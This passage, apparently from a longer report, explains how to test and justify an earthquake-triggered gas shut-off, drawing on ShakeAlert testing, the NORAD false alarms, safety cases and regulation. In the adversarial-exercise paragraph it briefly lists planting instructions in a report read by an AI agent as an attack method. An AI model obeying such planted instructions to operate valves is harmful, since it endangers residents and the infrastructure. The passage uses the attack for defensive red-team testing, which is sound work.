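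Next, the engineers should inject faults. They can silence seismometers, freeze their readings, delay a link or send plausible false values. They should then compare the controller's response with the written trigger condition. If each of the 12 seismometers can be quiet, voting or missing, there are 3¹², or 531,441, combinations, and a computer can try them all. The engineers should also combine faults with real recordings, for example by removing five seismometers halfway through an earthquake. The tests should include the pattern of bad readings that caused the December 2025 Nevada alert.

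In an adversarial exercise, a team tries to make a copy of the system close its valves, or keep them open during a simulated earthquake. The team might forge readings, deceive the duty engineer by phone or plant instructions in a report that an AI agent reads. If the team fails, the company learns only that this team couldn't do either in the time it had. The exercise doesn't produce a failure rate, so it is mainly useful for finding weaknesses.

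The controller can then run beside the live system. It receives the same readings and records what it would have done, but it isn't connected to the valves. This exposes problems with real links, clocks and noise that a replay can miss. Two weeks without a false activation would show only that the rate is below 78 a year, so a short run is better for finding crashes than rare errors.

A long silent run also leaves the district unprotected. A working shut-off would bring a net gain of about $3.75 million a year, so running silently for four years would cost about $15 million on average, as much as three false closures. If the earlier tests went well, the company could reasonably run the system silently for a year and then move to a limited release.

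That release could cover one zone, where a false closure costs $1.25 million. It would test whether the valve turns, the crews arrive and residents understand the messages. It would add very little evidence about damaging earthquakes, because one probably wouldn't hit the zone during the trial.

### How ShakeAlert scores its software

*Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System* (Cochran, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) describes a testing platform that ShakeAlert introduced in 2016 and that is independent of software development. Candidate software runs for at least two weeks on servers that duplicate the live ones and receive the same data, while engineers compare its processor load, memory use and other measures with those of the live system.

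The platform also replays more than 120 past events. These include local earthquakes since 1999, sensor calibrations, dead channels, leap-second corrections, and distant earthquakes that had caused false alerts. Each replay of a local earthquake starts two minutes before the event and ends five minutes after it.

The original scoring compared the first alert with the official earthquake catalogue:

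| Measure | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Matches the catalogue | Wrong by 2.0 or more |
| Location | Matches the catalogue | Wrong by 100 km or more |
| Start time | Matches the catalogue | Wrong by 15 seconds or more |
| Speed of the alert | Arrives when P-waves should have reached the four nearest stations | Arrives too late for anywhere with at least light shaking |

The three accuracy measures made up two thirds of an alert's score, and speed made up the other third. A missed earthquake scored zero, and each false alert took one percentage point off the average for the whole test. In one test of 40 historic earthquakes, the software produced 28 useful matches and 4 accurate alerts that came too late, and missed the other 8.

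The penalty implies a trade-off between missed earthquakes and false alerts that changes with the number of earthquakes in the test. In a test of 40 earthquakes, missing one that would have scored 80% lowers the average by two points, as much as two false alerts. In a test of 80, the same miss lowers the average by one point, as much as one false alert. The gas company shouldn't copy this formula, because a miss in its district does 39 times as much harm as a false closure, regardless of how many recordings the company replays.

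ShakeAlert's software can also produce different results from the same recording. It runs several calculations at once, and the order in which they finish affects which station data are available for each estimate. The estimates generally vary by less than 5%, but the number of alerts can change. To account for this, Cochran and colleagues describe running four to eight copies and averaging the results. Averages are useful for comparing versions, but if one run in eight wrongly closed the gas valves, a reviewer should treat that run as a failure.

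#### What the tests missed before Ridgecrest

The early tests suited moderate earthquakes. They scored only the first estimate, which makes sense when an earthquake is over before an update could help, but a large earthquake keeps growing after the first alert. The replays also left out late data and station outages. The large earthquakes in the collection came from years when the network had fewer stations. One measure of predicted shaking gave most weight to the many places that shook weakly.

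This tuning produced very few false alerts, and ShakeAlert began public alerts in Los Angeles County on 1 January 2019. That July, earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest in southern California. McGuire and colleagues report that in the magnitude 6.4 earthquake, no place with strong shaking and a usable recording could have had a significant warning. In the magnitude 7.1 earthquake, 25% to 30% of such places could have had roughly 5 to 10 seconds of warning, but none of those with very strong shaking could have had a usable warning, even if alerts had arrived instantly.

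Delayed data caused part of the problem. The software also gave too much weight to an algorithm that used only the first four or five seconds of P-wave data from each station. Its magnitude estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if all the data had arrived on time.

McGuire and colleagues still consider the low false-alert rate necessary for public trust. That is a fair defence of the early priority on avoiding false alerts, but the tests had given little information about the earthquakes in which warnings matter most. *Exploring the next generation of EEW testing* addressed large earthquakes, satellite-positioning data and station delays, focusing on Ridgecrest.

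The two measures described earlier, which reward long warnings before strong shaking and penalise excessive alerts, entered formal testing in February 2022. In the magnitude 6.4 Ferndale earthquake that December, places with strong shaking had up to 23 seconds of warning, though some had none. A direct comparison with Ridgecrest is unreliable because the two earthquakes differed in location and station coverage. The offline tests still leave out the time needed to collect data and deliver alerts, typically about 5 seconds, so a 10-second warning in a test may give a person only 5 seconds.

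### When a test sets off the alarm

Tests can cause false activations. On 9 November 1979, a warning of a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD (the joint US–Canadian air defence command), the Pentagon's command centre and the headquarters of the US bomber force. Test data had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts the incident using declassified documents.

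Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display had shown more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Other command centres received some sensor data directly, so officials there noticed contradictions within a minute. Staff judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

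Brown told Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data passed as real by other routes on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, software that was still being checked at a radar site treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position.

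Staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. The participants received 72 hours' notice before the second test. Test lights were on in the NORAD command post, and a voice line connected the sites.

In June 1980, a routine check of NORAD's communication links caused a false alarm. NORAD tested the links by sending attack warnings with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty component replaced some of the zeros with other digits, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber force took defensive measures again.

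NORAD later opened a separate $16 million test facility and changed its line checks to a standard test format. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979. Separating the test equipment was a sound remedy partly because it didn't depend on finding the failure's cause.

The gas company should likewise give its test controller no connection to the valves, and use different authentication keys for tests so that a live valve rejects any test order that reaches it. A line check should be a different kind of message from a closing order, so that a damaged digit can't turn one into the other.

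Every test message and screen also needs an unmistakable test label, and any service that forwards a test message must keep the label. During drills, crews should say "exercise" in each radio message, since software in Colorado mistook firefighters' practice for a real fire. An attacker could forge a test label, so a live controller that receives a message marked as a test should report a fault, treat that reading as missing and keep responding to other readings.

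Tests at a separate facility can't show whether the real valves work, so technicians still have to test those one zone at a time. The chance of a damaging earthquake during a one-hour test is about 1 in 440,000. A technician who forgets to re-arm the controller creates a much larger risk, so the controller should sound an alarm if it stays in maintenance mode longer than planned.

### A safety case for the gas shut-off

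Even after a system passes its tests, someone has to explain why the results justify letting it act. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bloomfield and colleagues divide one into claims, evidence for them and arguments connecting the two. A broad claim such as "the system is safe" is too vague to test, so whoever writes the safety case breaks it into smaller ones.

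They also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, and an undercutting one suggests that the evidence doesn't support it. If the controller missed several replayed earthquakes, that would rebut the claim that it catches nearly all of them. If the engineers had chosen the threshold using the same recordings, that would undercut the claim even if the controller caught every earthquake in them.

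The gas company's case could look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller follows its trigger condition | It gave the right answer for all 531,441 sensor combinations | Messages may arrive in an order that nobody tested |
| It closes the valves falsely less than once in 40 years | Noise replays, fault tests and one quiet year | The share of faults that affect all sensors is a guess |
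| It catches at least 95% of damaging earthquakes | It caught all 59 in the replay | The recordings come from other districts, with other pipes |
| Forged messages can't close the valves | The adversarial team failed | Another team might succeed |
| The company can limit and undo a false closure | Crews stopped a test closure and relit a sample of homes | A whole district in January would be harder |

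The third claim is the weakest. Even if the seismometers measure the shaking perfectly, the company doesn't know whether its own pipes survive shaking below 200 gal. If the threshold missed 20% of the earthquakes that break the pipes, the district would lose about $780,000 a year. By comparison, if shared faults made up 20% of false sensor trips instead of 5%, the extra false closures would cost about $375,000 a year.

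The company could strengthen this link by comparing its pipes with those that broke in past earthquakes elsewhere, and by inspecting its own pipes after every moderate tremor. Until then, it should describe the 95% figure as a result for the replayed earthquakes, not for the district.

People who want to launch a system may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The company should give that job to someone who doesn't answer to the project's manager, and should decide before the tests which results would stop the launch.

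### What standards and law require

The general standard, IEC 61508, grades a safety function largely by how often it fails when needed. For functions needed no more than once a year, the lowest of its four levels allows a failure probability between 1% and 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A shut-off that misses 5% of damaging earthquakes would fall within the lowest level on this measure, even if it also closed the valves falsely once a month. Under IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, the owner sets the acceptable rate of false trips.

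These standards fit the fixed rule and the guard much better than they fit a learned model. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at its three highest safety integrity levels, and it has no complete method for showing that a neural network is safe.

One high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers AI safety components for gas, water, heating and electricity supply and for road traffic. Another covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sends and prioritises emergency services. A fixed rule written entirely by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the Act could cover the gas company's learned model but not its 200 gal rule.

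The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the two categories above and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Providers will have to manage risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, state its accuracy and monitor it in use. For both categories, they can generally assess their own compliance. The Act sets no maximum rate of false activation. Its definition of a serious incident includes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, so a false gas closure that crews reverse in ten days might not qualify unless it also harmed people or property.

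In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. It recommends testing before deployment, human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and advises against using language models for safety decisions. This supports keeping a language-model agent away from the gas valves. But the guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many false activations are acceptable or what an owner should do where neither state is safe.

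Rules on who may act, such as China's rules on earthquake alerts, don't set an acceptable error rate either, so the gas company has to choose its own limit and defend it in the safety case, which a regulator should check.

### Monitoring, review and retesting

After the launch, the company can learn more from near misses than from activations, which should be rare. Twelve seismometers that each trip falsely 0.5 times a year will produce about six false trips a year. If two or three often trip together, the company has found a shared fault before that fault causes enough votes to close the valves. The company should also track late readings, as it already does with maintenance time and blocked proposals.

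Incident reviews should also cover events where the system succeeded. After the Cape Mendocino earthquake, Lux and colleagues listed ShakeAlert's handling of false readings among the issues to address, even though a false reading had, by luck, helped that day.

Reviewers who look only at the broken part can miss why the error got through. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan criticised American defence officials for blaming the NORAD alarms on cheap chips and wrongly loaded tapes instead of weaknesses in the organisation. The faulty chip in June 1980 led to a false alarm because the messages used to check the lines looked like attack warnings and nobody compared the outgoing messages with the original data. GAO reports that NORAD corrected both weaknesses.

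Every change to a model, sensor, link or threshold requires new tests. Even a better seismometer can cause errors in a learned model if it records noise differently, so the company should run the old and new instruments side by side before using the new one's readings in launch decisions. The old model's trouble-free years aren't evidence that a new model is reliable, so the company should repeat the replays and fault tests, including every past incident, and then run the new model alongside the old one without letting it act.

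An urgent security fix may be needed too soon for weeks of silent running. The company can automate the replays and fault tests so that they finish overnight, install the fix on the backup controller first, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one causes problems.
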